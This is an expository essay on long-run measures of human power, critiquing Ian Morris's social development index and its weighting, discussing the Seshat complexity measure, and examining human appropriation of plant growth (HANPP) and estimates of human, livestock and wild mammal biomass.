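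He gives another example from 1800. Morris estimates that the West then captured about 6 percent more energy per person than the East, which gives it slightly more than 2 extra points on the index. That is over four times the points the West gained for all its military progress between 3000 BCE and 1800 CE. A gap of 6 percent could easily come from climate or diet. In 2008, for instance, Canadians used twice as much energy per person as the Japanese, and North Koreans nearly twice as much as Filipinos.

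War-making and information technology became the main sources of growth in the twentieth century, supplying 492 of the 736 points that the Western total gained between 1900 and 2000, about two thirds. Without these two traits, the total would have grown 2.5-fold instead of 5.3-fold. The scores for both traits are based on rough ratios. Morris put the twentieth-century growth in war-making capacity at 50 to 1, but called this a "guesstimate" and thought 100 to 1 just as plausible.

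But changing that ratio would hardly affect the rise in the total. At 50 to 1, war-making rises from 5 points to 250, and at 100 to 1 it rises from 2.5 to 250. Any trait that grows more than tenfold adds between 225 and 250 points, even if it grows a millionfold. The size of the twentieth-century jump therefore depends mostly on Morris's decision to give each trait 250 points, and much less on how fast weapons or computers improved.

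The four traits have grown by such different factors since 1 CE that the result depends largely on how one combines them. The table uses Morris's scores for the West. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores.

| | Score in 1 CE | Score in 2000 | Growth factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 33.78 | 250 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Organization | 9.36 | 156.37 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
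| War-making capacity | 0.12 | 250 | 2,083 | 11.0 |
| Information technology | 0.04 | 250 | 6,250 | 12.6 |
| Sum of the four | 43.30 | 906.37 | 21 | 4.4 |
| Geometric mean of the four | 1.11 | 222.3 | 200 | 7.6 |

From 1 CE to 2000, the sum of the West's four trait scores grows 21-fold and their geometric mean 200-fold. The sum's growth depends on the year in which the traits have equal weight. If Morris had given each trait 250 points in 1 CE instead of 2000 and kept every ratio the same, the West would have grown about 2,090-fold, from 1,000 points to about 2.1 million. The slowest-growing traits make up most of the starting score if the weights are equal in 2000, and the fastest-growing traits make up most of the final score if they are equal in 1 CE. There is no historical reason to prefer either year.

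The geometric mean avoids this problem because changing a trait's scale leaves its growth factor unchanged. Using it amounts to averaging the number of times each of the four traits doubled. But that gives a doubling of literacy the same weight as a doubling of firewood, firepower or city size, which is as arbitrary as giving the traits equal points. It also gives the most influence to the traits with the weakest evidence, war-making and information technology, which account for 77 percent of the doublings. The 6,250-fold growth in information technology is the product of a 25-fold rise in skills and a 250-fold rise in the power of the tools, and the figure of 250 is itself the product of Morris's two judgments, 50 and 5. If electronic media had improved 500-fold in the twentieth century instead of 50-fold, the geometric mean would have grown about 360-fold. The sum would still have grown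 21-fold, but only because Roman literacy contributes almost nothing to it.

The West scores zero for organization, war-making and information technology in 10,000 BCE, so the geometric mean is also zero and has no growth factor from that date. The sum rises 166-fold, from 5.45 to 906.37 in 2000 CE, but the starting score is all energy. In Morris's tables, all four Western scores first exceed zero in 3000 BCE. From then to 2000 CE, the geometric mean grows about 1,450-fold and the sum 67-fold. Morris gave war-making 0.01 points in 3000 BCE because it was a conveniently round number. If he had chosen 0.001, the geometric mean would have grown almost 1.8 times as much.

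The choice between the two averages also implies a view of how the traits work together. Adding them assumes they are substitutes, so a society can offset the loss of its army by capturing more energy. Multiplying them assumes they depend more on each other, so a society with plenty of energy but almost no army scores badly. Real societies probably fall somewhere in between, but nobody has measured where. Keeping the traits separate avoids the problem. In a survey of long-run measures of human well-being, Luke Muehlhauser used energy capture and Morris's war-making score as two different measures, so he didn't need to weight them against each other.

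### How much error the index can bear

Morris built his index to test both explanations of Western dominance that rely on ancient, permanent advantages and those that rely on recent luck. By his scores, the West led for 92.5 percent of the time since the end of the ice age, but the East led from 541 to 1773, and he thinks this pattern counts against both. He accepts that his scores are wrong. To see how wrong they would have to be to overturn his conclusions, he raised every score on one side by a fixed percentage and lowered every score on the other side by the same percentage.

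| Assumed error | Result |
|---|---|
| None | West leads 92.5 percent of the time |
| West 10 percent higher, East 10 percent lower | East still leads for seven centuries |
| West 10 percent lower, East 10 percent higher | West leads 56 percent of the time |
| West 20 percent higher, East 20 percent lower | West always leads |
| West 20 percent lower, East 20 percent higher | East leads 90 percent of the time |

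Morris's tables support the claim that errors of 10 percent would not change the broad pattern, though not by a wide margin. The East had its largest relative lead in 800 CE, with 39.96 points to the West's 28.94. Errors of 16 percent in opposite directions would erase that lead and every other Eastern lead at the dates he measured. Opposite errors of 12 percent would erase the Western lead in the time of Augustus, which was 43.30 points to 34.20.

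It is harder to establish whether the errors are below 10 percent. Morris argues that larger ones lead to absurd results. If Western scores should be 20 percent higher and Eastern ones 20 percent lower, Rome in 1 CE would have been only 5 points behind industrial Japan in 1900. With the errors reversed, the West would have caught up with the East only in 1828 and fallen behind again in 2003. The economic historian Eric Jones (2013), reviewing *The Measure of Civilization* for EH.Net, objected that Morris used historians' impressions to decide how wrong the index could be, even though he had built it because those impressions had failed to settle the argument.

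The objection is fair, but the absurd results are still good evidence against errors of 20 percent that run in opposite directions through the whole of history. They do little to rule out a large error at one date or in one trait, and the evidence is uncertain enough to easily allow such errors. Morris calls his figure of 24,000 people for Erlitou, a Chinese city of about 1750 BCE, probably the most reliable population estimate for the prehistoric East, yet it is the midpoint of a range from 18,000 to 30,000, or 25 percent either way. For Athens in 430 BCE, a standard reference work gives 155,000 people, while Morris thinks 30,000 to 40,000 is right.

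Errors in energy capture affect the early totals far more than such errors in city sizes, which hardly change them. If Romans used about 10,000 kcal per person a day, as Malanima's work suggests, their energy score would fall from 33.78 to about 11 and the Western total from 43.30 to about 20, a drop of more than half. Malanima counts fewer uses of energy than Morris, so the true correction would be smaller, but probably still far more than 10 percent.

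Such a mistake might not change which region was ahead, since Malanima believes that farming societies used similar amounts of energy. Morris also set many early Eastern figures by comparing archaeological finds with Western ones. For example, he put China at 17,000 kcal in 1000 BCE because it seemed comparable to the West a thousand years earlier. If the Western figure is too high, the Eastern one probably is as well, and the two errors partly cancel in a comparison of the regions, but not in a growth factor. With Romans at 10,000 kcal, the Western total would have grown about 44-fold since 1 CE instead of 21-fold. Morris's test therefore gives some support to his ranking of East and West but almost none to the amount of growth.

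Currie criticizes scoring by comparison because it builds part of the answer into the index. His example is Ming China, whose war-making capacity Morris rated by comparing it unfavorably with that of the Habsburg and Ottoman empires. He also thinks Morris should have designed the scores from the start to limit the dominance of energy. Morris checked for that problem by taking logarithms of the scores before adding them, and found basically the same pattern.

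Currie's check is more convincing because it uses city sizes alone. The West starts ahead, the East comes close around 1100 BCE, and the West regains a clear lead with Rome. China then has the largest cities from 600 to 1800 CE, London is the largest by 1900, and Tokyo is the largest in 2000. This evidence is largely separate from the full index and gives nearly the same order, so the broad ranking is probably sound.

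Jones also suggested that errors in the index might multiply instead of adding up. Errors in different traits add up, and those in war-making and information technology are too small before 1900 to affect the total much. But errors within each of these two traits multiply, because Morris worked backward through a chain of ratios. If his ratios for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries are both half as large as they should be, his war-making score for 1800 is four times too high. Jones doubted that other scholars would find such mistakes, since most academics lack the resources to replace Morris's evidence.

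Simple errors can be as large as the differences Morris wants to measure. His table gives the East a total of 45.29 points in 1700, but its four component scores add up to 42.29. If scores changed at a steady rate between 1700 and 1800, his totals imply that the West overtook the East in about 1784, and the corrected sum moves the date to about 1761. Morris gives the year as 1773, and Pomeranz found 1771 in the 2010 book. The true date could easily be decades from any of these, so "the eighteenth century" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

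Morris published the index twice, in support of *Why the West Rules—For Now* in 2010 and as *The Measure of Civilization* in 2013. The later book seems to be a fuller account of the same scores, not a revision. According to Christopher Chase-Dunn's 2013 review, Morris originally wrote most of it as a data appendix to the earlier book. When Morris presented the later book in 2013, he gave London 61.8 points for 1900 and New York 156.37 for 2000, the same scores as in 2010. Princeton University Press's description of it also repeats the earlier pattern, with the West ahead 90 percent of the time and the East ahead from about 550 to 1750. Criticisms of either book therefore apply to both.

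### Seshat and other composite scores

Anthropologists had been combining traits into scores since the 1950s, using large files of ethnographic reports. Their indices agreed with one another 87 to 94 percent of the time, according to Morris, but they usually described a single culture at a single moment, so they could not measure growth. Pomeranz doubts that any one scale can cover all of history. He would prefer separate indices for periods of medium length, each with variables that suit its conditions. That would make comparisons within a period more meaningful, but calculating a growth factor for the whole Holocene would then require some way of joining the scales.

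The largest recent effort is Seshat, a databank of past societies that Currie helped to create. Historians and archaeologists supply or check information on their own regions, so the project can cover more of the world than one scholar could. Seshat's researchers deliberately record overlapping traits, which Morris wanted to avoid, so that if evidence for one trait is missing, they can use another.

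In 2018, Peter Turchin, Currie and their colleagues used the databank to build a statistical measure of social complexity covering 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of administration, writing and money. The measure leaves out energy capture and weapons, so it is closest to Morris's scores for organization and information technology.

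They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the characteristics that varies most from one society to another. The weights depend on how strongly the characteristics rise and fall together, so nobody has to decide how many points each deserves. A single weighted sum captured about three quarters of the variation among the societies, because a society with a large population usually also had more officials, more writing and more developed money. That supports Morris's belief that most plausible sets of characteristics would produce a similar ranking. In a later study from 2022, Turchin and colleagues concluded that productive farming and military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons, contributed most to the growth of complexity.

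The sample of 414 societies is less varied than its size implies, because each region supplies about 14 on average, and many of these inherited writing or administration from their predecessors. Missing evidence is a more serious problem. In 2019, Seshat researchers argued in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the result depended on treating missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that they were absent, and the original team retracted the paper in 2021. The dispute was about religion and largely doesn't affect the 2018 measure, but early societies left fewer records of administration and money too.

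Seshat's measure also has no natural zero. Zero on a principal component is normally the sample average, and simpler societies score below it. A society that moves from 1 to 2 has therefore not become twice as complex, just as a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 10. The measure can rank societies and show when complexity rose quickly, but it cannot provide a growth factor to compare with Morris's 21-fold or 200-fold increases.

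## The human share of plant growth

The human share of plant growth runs from zero to 100 percent, whereas Seshat's measure has no natural zero. The share is also based on a physical quantity, the carbon that land plants add each year, which is defined the same way for a forager's hunting ground as for a wheat field. People can take a large part of that growth only by leaving less for other species, so the share seems well suited to measuring power over others.

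### Potential growth, losses and harvest

Net primary production (NPP) is the plant matter that photosynthesis produces each year, minus what the plants use up in respiration. Animals, fungi and many microorganisms live on it, directly or by eating one another. On land it amounts to roughly 55 to 60 billion tons of carbon a year.

People reduce what other species get in two ways. They replace natural vegetation with fields, pastures and buildings, which usually grow less, and they harvest much of what does grow. Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, add the two effects together and call the sum human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP). If *P* is the potential NPP that natural vegetation would have without any land use, *A* is the actual NPP, and *R* is the NPP that remains in the ecosystem after harvest, then the land-use loss is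 *P* − *A*, the harvest is *A* − *R*, and

HANPP = (*P* − *A*) + (*A* − *R*) = *P* − *R*.

Researchers usually report the result as a percentage of *P*. The harvest includes what livestock graze and all the plant matter that harvesting or deliberate burning kills, such as roots and stalks, so it is far larger than the food people eat. In 2000, about a third of the harvest had no economic use. Of the rest, about 60 percent fed animals, and people ate only 14 percent as plant foods.

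Suppose a farmer in 1910 clears a hectare of forest that would have grown 4.80 tons of carbon a year, and plants crops. The table shows the HANPP calculation for this field and for a similar one in 2005. The figures come from world averages for cropland in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013).

| Tons of carbon per hectare per year | 1910 | 2005 |
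|---|---|---|
| Potential NPP (*P*) | 4.80 | 5.57 |
| Land-use loss (*P* − *A*) | 2.35 | 1.17 |
| Actual NPP (*A*) | 2.45 | 4.40 |
| Harvest (*A* − *R*) | 1.97 | 3.84 |
| Remaining NPP (*R*) | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| HANPP (*P* − *R*) | 4.32 | 5.01 |
| HANPP as a share of potential NPP | 90 percent | 90 percent |

The harvest nearly doubled between 1910 and 2005, but HANPP stayed at 90 percent of potential growth because better farming reduced the land-use loss by as much as the harvest grew. Other species got about half a ton from the field in both years.

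Nobody can observe potential NPP on land that people already farm, so researchers calculate it with computer models of vegetation. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues point out in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (2025) that these models can be tested only in places without human influence. Most of the models give a global potential NPP near 60 billion tons of carbon, but one gives 78 billion.

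### Why estimates range from 3 to 55 percent

In 1973 the ecologists Robert Whittaker and Gene Likens estimated that people directly use about 3 percent of all plant growth on land, as food, timber and other plant matter. In 1986 Peter Vitousek and colleagues published three estimates. Their low estimate was also about 3 percent. Their intermediate estimate, 27 percent, added all growth on cropland and tree plantations, as well as plant matter that people cleared or burned. Their high estimate, 39 percent, also included growth lost through land conversion.

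For the 1910 hectare, the low definition would count only the part of the 1.97 tons that people and livestock consumed. The intermediate definition would count all 2.45 tons that the field grew, including what insects and birds ate. The high definition would add the 2.35 tons lost through clearing, for a total of 4.80 tons, or 100 percent. Haberl and colleagues' later definition gives 4.32 tons because it excludes the growth left for other species. That definition follows a 1990 proposal by David Wright, who wanted to estimate how many species human land use endangers.

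| Estimate | What counts as appropriated | Share of potential NPP on land |
|---|---|---|
| Whittaker and Likens, 1973 | Plant matter people use directly | 3 percent |
| Vitousek, low | Plant matter people use directly | 3 percent |
| Vitousek, intermediate | Also all growth on cropland and plantations, clearing and fires | 27 percent |
| Vitousek, high | Also growth lost through land conversion | 39 percent |
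| Wright, 1990 | Land-use loss and harvest, without wood and fires | 20 to 30 percent |

Vitousek's highest estimate, that people already took about 40 percent of plant growth on land, became the best known. Some economists and ecologists argued from it that human numbers and consumption could not multiply much further. Later research disproved their assumption that appropriation must grow in step with the economy.

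In *Human Appropriation of Photosynthesis Products* (2001), Rojstaczer, Sterling and Moore used Vitousek's intermediate definition and let every input vary within its likely error. They got a range of 10 to 55 percent and concluded that one could hardly tell whether human use was near a crisis level. Haberl and colleagues attribute the wide range of published results to differing definitions, but that can't explain this range, which comes from a single definition. Their stronger objection is that Rojstaczer's team used world averages although detailed maps already existed. A recalculation from such maps came close to Vitousek's original estimates.

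That recalculation was part of *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production*, a 2007 assessment by Haberl, Erb, Krausmann and colleagues. By their own definition, HANPP in 2000 was 15.6 billion tons of carbon, or 23.8 percent of potential NPP. Harvest made up 53 percent of this, land-use losses 40 percent and human-caused fires 7 percent. Scientific American reported that HANPP ranged from 11 percent of potential NPP in central Asia to 63 percent in southern Asia.

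These percentages apply only to land. The oceans supply about half of the planet's plant growth, and people harvest very little of that directly, since they mostly catch animals. HANPP's share of all plant growth on Earth is therefore about half its share on land.

Researchers must also choose between measuring the plant growth that people take from a region's land and the growth used to produce what its inhabitants consume. International trade in plant and animal products moves the equivalent of 1.7 billion tons of HANPP a year, according to Haberl and colleagues. In 2000, ten countries, mainly in the Americas and Oceania, supplied 86 percent of it, and ten in East Asia and Europe consumed 59 percent. A country that imports much of its food can therefore have a low HANPP at home while causing a high one abroad.

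### How HANPP doubled while the economy grew 17-fold

Krausmann and colleagues calculated HANPP for nine years between 1910 and 2005. It rose from 6.9 to 14.8 billion tons of carbon, or from 13 to 25 percent of potential NPP. Population grew 3.7-fold over the same period and economic output more than 17-fold. HANPP therefore doubled 1.1 times, population 1.9 times and output 4.1 times.

HANPP per person fell from 3.9 to 2.3 tons a year, nearly all of it after 1950. It fell because people each harvested nearly a quarter less plant matter, and because HANPP per ton harvested also fell by nearly a quarter, from 2.1 tons to 1.6.

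Fossil fuels account for much of the first change. People ate more and used more timber for building and paper, but coal, oil and gas replaced most of the firewood they would otherwise have burned. Tractors replaced horses and oxen, which had needed land for their feed. In Austria before 1950, draft animals took 15 to 20 percent of all farmland and plant harvest. Livestock farming also became less wasteful. In 1961, animals grazed 29 tons of dry plant matter for every ton of meat, milk and other animal products, and by 2005 they grazed 17.

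Higher crop yields account for most of the second change. Farmers almost doubled the area under crops, from 7 to 13 million square kilometers, yet the total land-use loss on cropland was slightly lower in 2005 than in 1910. Krausmann and colleagues estimate that rising yields met about half of the increase in human consumption of plant matter since 1910. Fossil fuels also contributed by powering farm machinery and fertilizer factories. Agriculture used 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2005, while the energy in crops and their residues rose from 41 to 155 exajoules.

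The same study projects that HANPP will reach 27 to 29 percent by 2050 if past trends continue, but 44 percent if people also get another 250 exajoules a year from plants. Fossil fuels now supply more than 500 exajoules a year, so by the same proportions, replacing them all with plants would push HANPP to around 60 percent. Doughty (2016), in *Changing NPP consumption patterns in the Holocene*, finds that more than 82 percent of people live in countries that use more energy than all their plants could supply. Human energy use could grow so much more than HANPP because most of the added energy came from fossil fuels, which formed from plants that died millions of years ago.

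The doubling is fairly secure. When Krausmann and colleagues varied their data and assumptions, the increase stayed between 99 and 129 percent. But Reducing Suffering, a website on animal suffering, notes that they mostly set these error margins by educated guess. They also had no harvest data from some countries for 1910 and 1930, so they assumed those countries had the same share of their region's harvest as in 1950. Nobody records how much livestock graze, so the researchers estimated how much feed the animals needed and subtracted what farmers gave them.

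### The record since 1600

Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025), in *Breaching planetary boundaries*, used a vegetation model to extend the record back to 1600. They simulated HANPP for every year on a half-degree grid, with cells about 55 kilometers across at the equator, and found a strong increase since 1600. They also simulated the risk that changes in vegetation, water, carbon and nitrogen will destabilize an ecosystem.

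The researchers compared both measures with other indicators of ecosystem health to decide how much change was too much. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Biointegrity data viewer* gives the resulting limits for HANPP. A place leaves the safe zone when people take more than 5 percent of its natural growth, and enters the high-risk zone at 23 percent. By the two measures together, 60 percent of the world's land is now outside the safe zone and 38 percent is at high risk. In 1900 the figures were 37 and 14 percent, according to the institute's *60 percent of the world’s land area is in a precarious state* (2025). Some mid-latitude regions already showed worrying changes in 1600.

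The area outside the safe zone has therefore grown only 1.6-fold since 1900, partly because the limit is as low as 5 percent. Land that goes from 10 to 80 percent HANPP was already outside the safe zone. The high-risk area grew 2.7-fold. The limits are also less independent than they seem, because one of the indicators behind them, the human footprint index, counts farmland, population and infrastructure. The simulations for the seventeenth century also need maps of past land use, which depend heavily on population estimates.

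The most detailed recent data come from Matej and colleagues, who mapped 32 types of land use for every year from 1992 to 2020 at a resolution of about one kilometer. They estimated HANPP in 2020 at 11.7 billion tons, or 19 percent of potential NPP. Krausmann and colleagues estimated 25 percent for 2005, but the difference does not show that people now take less, because the two teams used different vegetation models and maps. Matej and colleagues also used the lower of two estimates of how much cattle eat, while earlier studies had used the higher.

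A third figure, 30 percent, appears in recent work on planetary boundaries, the limits within which human activity is thought to be safe for the Earth as a whole. *How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?* reports the figure, and *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* explains the method, which compares HANPP with the 55 billion tons that plants grew during most of the Holocene and sets the safe limit for human use at about a tenth of that. Against the same 55 billion tons, Krausmann and colleagues' total would be 27 percent and Matej and colleagues' 21 percent. The choice of baseline thus changes the share by about two percentage points, less than the choice of HANPP estimate does. The true share today is probably between 20 and 30 percent.

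Matej and colleagues' data also show how much farming has changed since 1910. The world's cropland now grows more than natural vegetation would in its place, so its land-use loss is negative. In Asia, people harvest 3.0 billion tons of carbon a year from cropland, more than the 2.8 billion that natural vegetation would grow there. Yet HANPP on that land is only 63 percent of potential NPP, because irrigated and fertilized fields grow so much that a good deal remains after harvest. In Africa, cropland still grows over a quarter less than natural vegetation would.

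As a result, the amount of land in use no longer explains most of the change in HANPP. *Land use intensification increasingly drives the spatiotemporal patterns* (2022) maps the changes from 1910 to 2010 and finds that more intensive use became the main driver, although the spread of farmland remained important in the tropics. Stenzel, Priesner and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping functional biosphere integrity via human appropriated NPP and ecosystem change*, report that future pressure from land use varies greatly between scenarios, depending on farm productivity and on how many energy crops people plant.

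### Foragers, early farmers and fire

No comparable series of HANPP covers the Holocene before 1600, but population and energy use give a rough lower limit for its start. The 4.4 million foragers of 10,000 BCE, at 5,000 kcal per person a day, used about 0.034 exajoules a year. By Krausmann and colleagues' figures for crops, a billion tons of plant carbon holds roughly 45 exajoules, so the 55 billion tons in a year's plant growth on land would hold about 2,500. The foragers therefore used about 0.0014 percent of this growth, or a few times that if one counts the plants their prey had eaten.

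But foragers also set fires, and HANPP includes whatever people burn. Ellis and colleagues report that by 10,000 BCE all human societies were changing their surroundings by burning, hunting, spreading useful species or other means. If these fires consumed 1 percent of plant growth, HANPP was some 700 times higher than an estimate based only on the foragers' energy use. A rise to 25 percent would then be 25-fold (4.6 doublings), compared with about 18,000-fold (14 doublings) if foragers burned nothing. This growth factor is the least certain of any measure so far, because nobody knows how much land foragers burned, and some of it would have burned anyway in natural fires.

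Maps of early settlement can't show how much plant growth people took, because people can live in a place without taking much of it. Ellis and colleagues estimate that people inhabited more than 95 percent of temperate woodland and 90 percent of tropical woodland in 10,000 BCE, but these areas include land with less than one person per square kilometer. Some early land use even increased the variety of plants or made room for other species. The maps also depend heavily on assumptions. An earlier version of the same reconstruction classified 82 percent of the world's land as uninhabited in 6000 BCE, whereas the newer one classifies only 27.5 percent as uninhabited in 10,000 BCE.

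Intensive land use is a better guide to HANPP. Ellis and colleagues call a landscape intensive if crops, pastures and towns cover at least a fifth of it. Such landscapes existed in parts of every world region by 1 CE and covered 51 percent of all land by 2017. They mostly spread gradually, but their spread sped up in the late nineteenth century and leveled off by the middle of the twentieth, when farmers began raising yields instead of clearing more land. The maps probably understate their early extent, because they leave out foragers' land use and underestimate early farming.

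Doughty estimates that the extinction of many large mammals around the end of the last ice age may have freed 2.2 to 5.3 percent of the world's NPP, which people eventually consumed. If total NPP is 55 billion tons of carbon, that is 1.2 to 2.9 billion tons, compared with the 6.9 billion that people appropriated in 1910. Early farmers could therefore expand for a long time by using plant growth that large animals no longer ate.

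Doughty estimates that people and their livestock began to consume more plant growth than all wild mammals only in about 1850. By then, farming was some ten thousand years old, people had inhabited most of the land for even longer, and the human population had grown more than 200-fold since 10,000 BCE. If power over other mammals means taking more of the food supply than they do, humans gained it very late in the Holocene.

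### How well HANPP measures power

Because HANPP is a share, it can at most quadruple from 25 percent, however much human abilities improve. It has grown slowly since 1910 partly because of this limit, but mostly because people learned to get more from the same land.

HANPP can fall when a society grows stronger as well as when it weakens, so a fall alone doesn't show whether farming improved or the economy collapsed. In Austria, according to Haberl and colleagues, it fell from about 60 to 50 percent between 1830 and 1995, counting only growth above ground, while the population doubled, the harvest grew by about 70 percent and forests expanded. In the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, it dropped from 22 to 16 percent after the communist farming system collapsed. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, it stayed between 60 and 70 percent from 1800 to 2000, while the country industrialized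 and then built and lost much of the largest empire in history.

Wasteful land use raises HANPP without adding to anyone's power to act. Damage to dryland soils destroys about 2 percent of the NPP on the world's land each year, and researchers count this as appropriation although nobody gains from it. Africans appropriated 5.8 tons of carbon each in 1910, well above the world average of 3.9 tons, although European empires ruled almost the whole continent. The figure was high largely because yields were low and people kept many animals. In 2020, HANPP was 20 percent of potential NPP in Africa and only 14 percent in northern America, which includes the United States, the country with the strongest armed forces.

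Irrigation can make HANPP negative even on land where people control almost every plant. Suppose a desert would naturally grow 100 tons of carbon a year, and farmers irrigate it so that it grows 500 tons. If they harvest 350 tons, 150 remain, and HANPP is 100 − 150, or −50 tons.

Defenders of HANPP can accept most of these objections, because they do not use it to measure what people gain. Vitousek and colleagues wanted to know what human use meant for other species, "which must use the leftovers". If a farmer clears a forest and wastes most of the growth, the forest's animals lose as much as if the farmer had used all of it, so on this view HANPP should count waste. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* similarly argues that high appropriation shuts out many other organisms. This is a good defense of HANPP as a measure of how much people take from other species, but anyone who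 relies on it gives up the claim that HANPP shows how much people can do.

Even as a measure of what remains for other species, HANPP has problems. The harvest figure for 2000 includes roots, stalks, dung and other matter that stayed in place and fed wild organisms. Reducing Suffering points out that this matter made up 2.46 of the 8.18 billion tons, or 30 percent. A more important problem is that potential NPP changes. In Krausmann and colleagues' model, it rose from 52 to 59 billion tons between 1910 and 2005, mainly because plants grow faster with more carbon dioxide in the air. Subtracting HANPP leaves about 45 billion tons for other species in 1910 and 44 billion in 2005, so their food supply fell by only about 2 percent while the human share nearly doubled.

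That result depends on a disputed effect. The same model shows NPP rising from 55 to 59 billion tons between 1980 and 2005, while one set of satellite estimates shows hardly any change from 1982 to 2009. Without the extra growth, the amount left for other species would have fallen by about a sixth since 1910. That drop would still be far smaller than the decline of roughly half since 1970 that the website cites from studies of wild animal populations.

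A ton of leftover growth also may not support the same life as before. Cropland can put as much carbon into new growth as the forest it replaced, but it stores far less and has a single crop in place of many plants. The land-use loss is then zero, and only the harvest adds to HANPP. Whatever the harvest leaves counts the same as growth left in a forest, although few forest animals can live in a field. There is some evidence that the amount left matters too, since Haberl and colleagues cite a few studies that found more species where more growth remains after harvest. But nobody has directly shown that taking more growth causes species to disappear, because no detailed maps exist of how many species each place would have without people.

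HANPP also measures only what people take, not what they could take. Wilderness still covers 36 percent of the land in Matej and colleagues' maps, and its HANPP is zero. Some of it is too cold or dry to farm, but people could clear much of the remaining rainforest within decades. A forest that survives because a government protects it has the same HANPP as one that nobody has ever reached, although people decide what happens to the animals only in the protected forest.

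## The weight of humans and livestock against wild mammals

Biomass, the total mass of a group of living things, measures wild animals directly, while the amount of plant growth that people leave untouched is a poor guide to how many animals live on it. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 1850 wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tons, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tons. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tons, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), so their share of mammal biomass has dropped from about half to 5 percent.

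The institute puts the rise in total weight at 700 percent for humans and 400 percent for domesticated mammals, or factors of 8 and 5. Most of the decline in wild mammals happened at sea, where the total weight of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tons to 40 million, largely because of industrial whaling. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all 5,000 species of wild land mammals do today.

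### How researchers weigh the world's mammals

Researchers estimate a species' biomass by multiplying the number of animals by their average mass. Human biomass is easy to estimate. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), the usual figure of 398 million tons is based on a population of 7.95 billion and an average mass of 50 kilograms, children included. For livestock, researchers multiply the United Nations' counts by typical weights in each region.

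Wild mammals are much harder to count than people or livestock. For *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues found worldwide population estimates for only 392 land species, about 6 percent of all land mammal species. Together these species weigh about 12 million tons. The researchers used them to train a statistical model that predicts a species' population density from its body mass, diet, taxonomic group, extinction risk and range size. They multiplied the predicted density by the area of the species' range and the average mass of an animal to estimate the species' total mass.

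Suppose the model predicts 2 animals per square kilometer for a species with a range of 100,000 square kilometers and an adult mass of 50 kilograms. The researchers assume that 40 percent of the animals are young and weigh half as much as adults, so the average mass is 40 kilograms. The 200,000 animals therefore weigh 8,000 tons. The 4,413 species that the team estimated this way add about 10 million tons, for a total of 22 million.

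The model's prediction for a single species is typically wrong by a factor of five or six, and by a factor of ten for the smallest animals. These errors partly cancel across thousands of species, unless most run in the same direction. The team estimates 13 to 38 million tons for wild land mammals and 20 to 80 million for marine mammals. Wild mammals would make up 3 percent of all mammal biomass at the lower ends of both ranges and 10 percent at the upper ends.

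The ecologist Luca Santini and colleagues proposed a different method, which multiplies each species' density, as measured in the field, by the size of its range. It gives 55 million tons for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues answered in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that biologists tend to study animals where they are common, so field densities are too high for a whole range. By Santini's method, eastern gray kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia 20 to 1, and there would be ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts have long estimated. The reply is convincing for these large, closely watched species, which supply most of the 55 million tons. It gives weaker support to the model's estimates for bats and rodents, which few people have counted. But even with 55 million tons of wild land mammals, the wild share would be only about 8 percent.

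*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) supports the same general picture with an earlier estimate, measured in carbon. About two thirds of a mammal is water and half of the rest is carbon, so its live weight is about six times the mass of its carbon.

| Million tons | 2018 estimate, carbon | 2018 estimate, live weight | 2023 census, live weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 360 | 390 |
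| Livestock (2023: all domesticated mammals) | 100 | 600 | 630 |
| Wild land mammals | 3 | 18 | 22 |
| Wild marine mammals | 4 | 24 | 39 |
| Wild share of the total | 4 percent | 4 percent | 6 percent |

Yinon Bar-On and Ron Milo worked on both estimates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams. Cattle make up 420 of the 630 million tons of domesticated mammals in the 2023 census. Pet and feral dogs weigh about 20 million tons, nearly as much as all wild land mammals.

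The figures for 1850 are less certain. Our World in Data considers the estimate of 200 million tons for humans and domesticated mammals much more reliable than the 50 million for wild land mammals, since nobody was counting most wild species at the time.

### Why published ratios range from 6 to 50

News reports give very different figures for how much people and their animals outweigh wildlife, mostly because they compare different groups. The table uses the 2023 census.

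| Comparison | Million tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans to all wild mammals | 390 to 61 | 6 |
| Domesticated mammals to all wild mammals | 630 to 61 | 10 |
| Domesticated mammals to wild marine mammals | 630 to 39 | 16 |
| Humans and domesticated mammals to all wild mammals | 1,020 to 61 | 17 |
| Domesticated mammals to wild land mammals | 630 to 22 | 29 |
| Humans and domesticated mammals to wild land mammals | 1,020 to 22 | 46 |

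The Weizmann Institute's *The Weight of Responsibility* (2023) rounds two of these ratios to 15 and 30. Butler Nature's *For every kilogram of wild land mammal there are over 50 kilograms* (2024) uses the last comparison, which comes to 51 if one rounds the mass of wild land mammals down to 20 million tons. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that humans and livestock together outweigh all wild mammals by about 10 to 1, but the estimates give 17 or 18 to 1 for that comparison and about 10 to 1 for domesticated mammals alone.

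*Circling the drain* puts wildlife at only 1 percent of the 1,850 million tons of vertebrate biomass in 2015. That total can't include fish, which Bar-On and colleagues estimate at about 4,200 million tons. It also implies about 1,400 million tons of domesticated animals, more than twice the figure in the 2023 census, so the 1 percent can't be compared with the other shares.

### From 100,000 years ago to 1850

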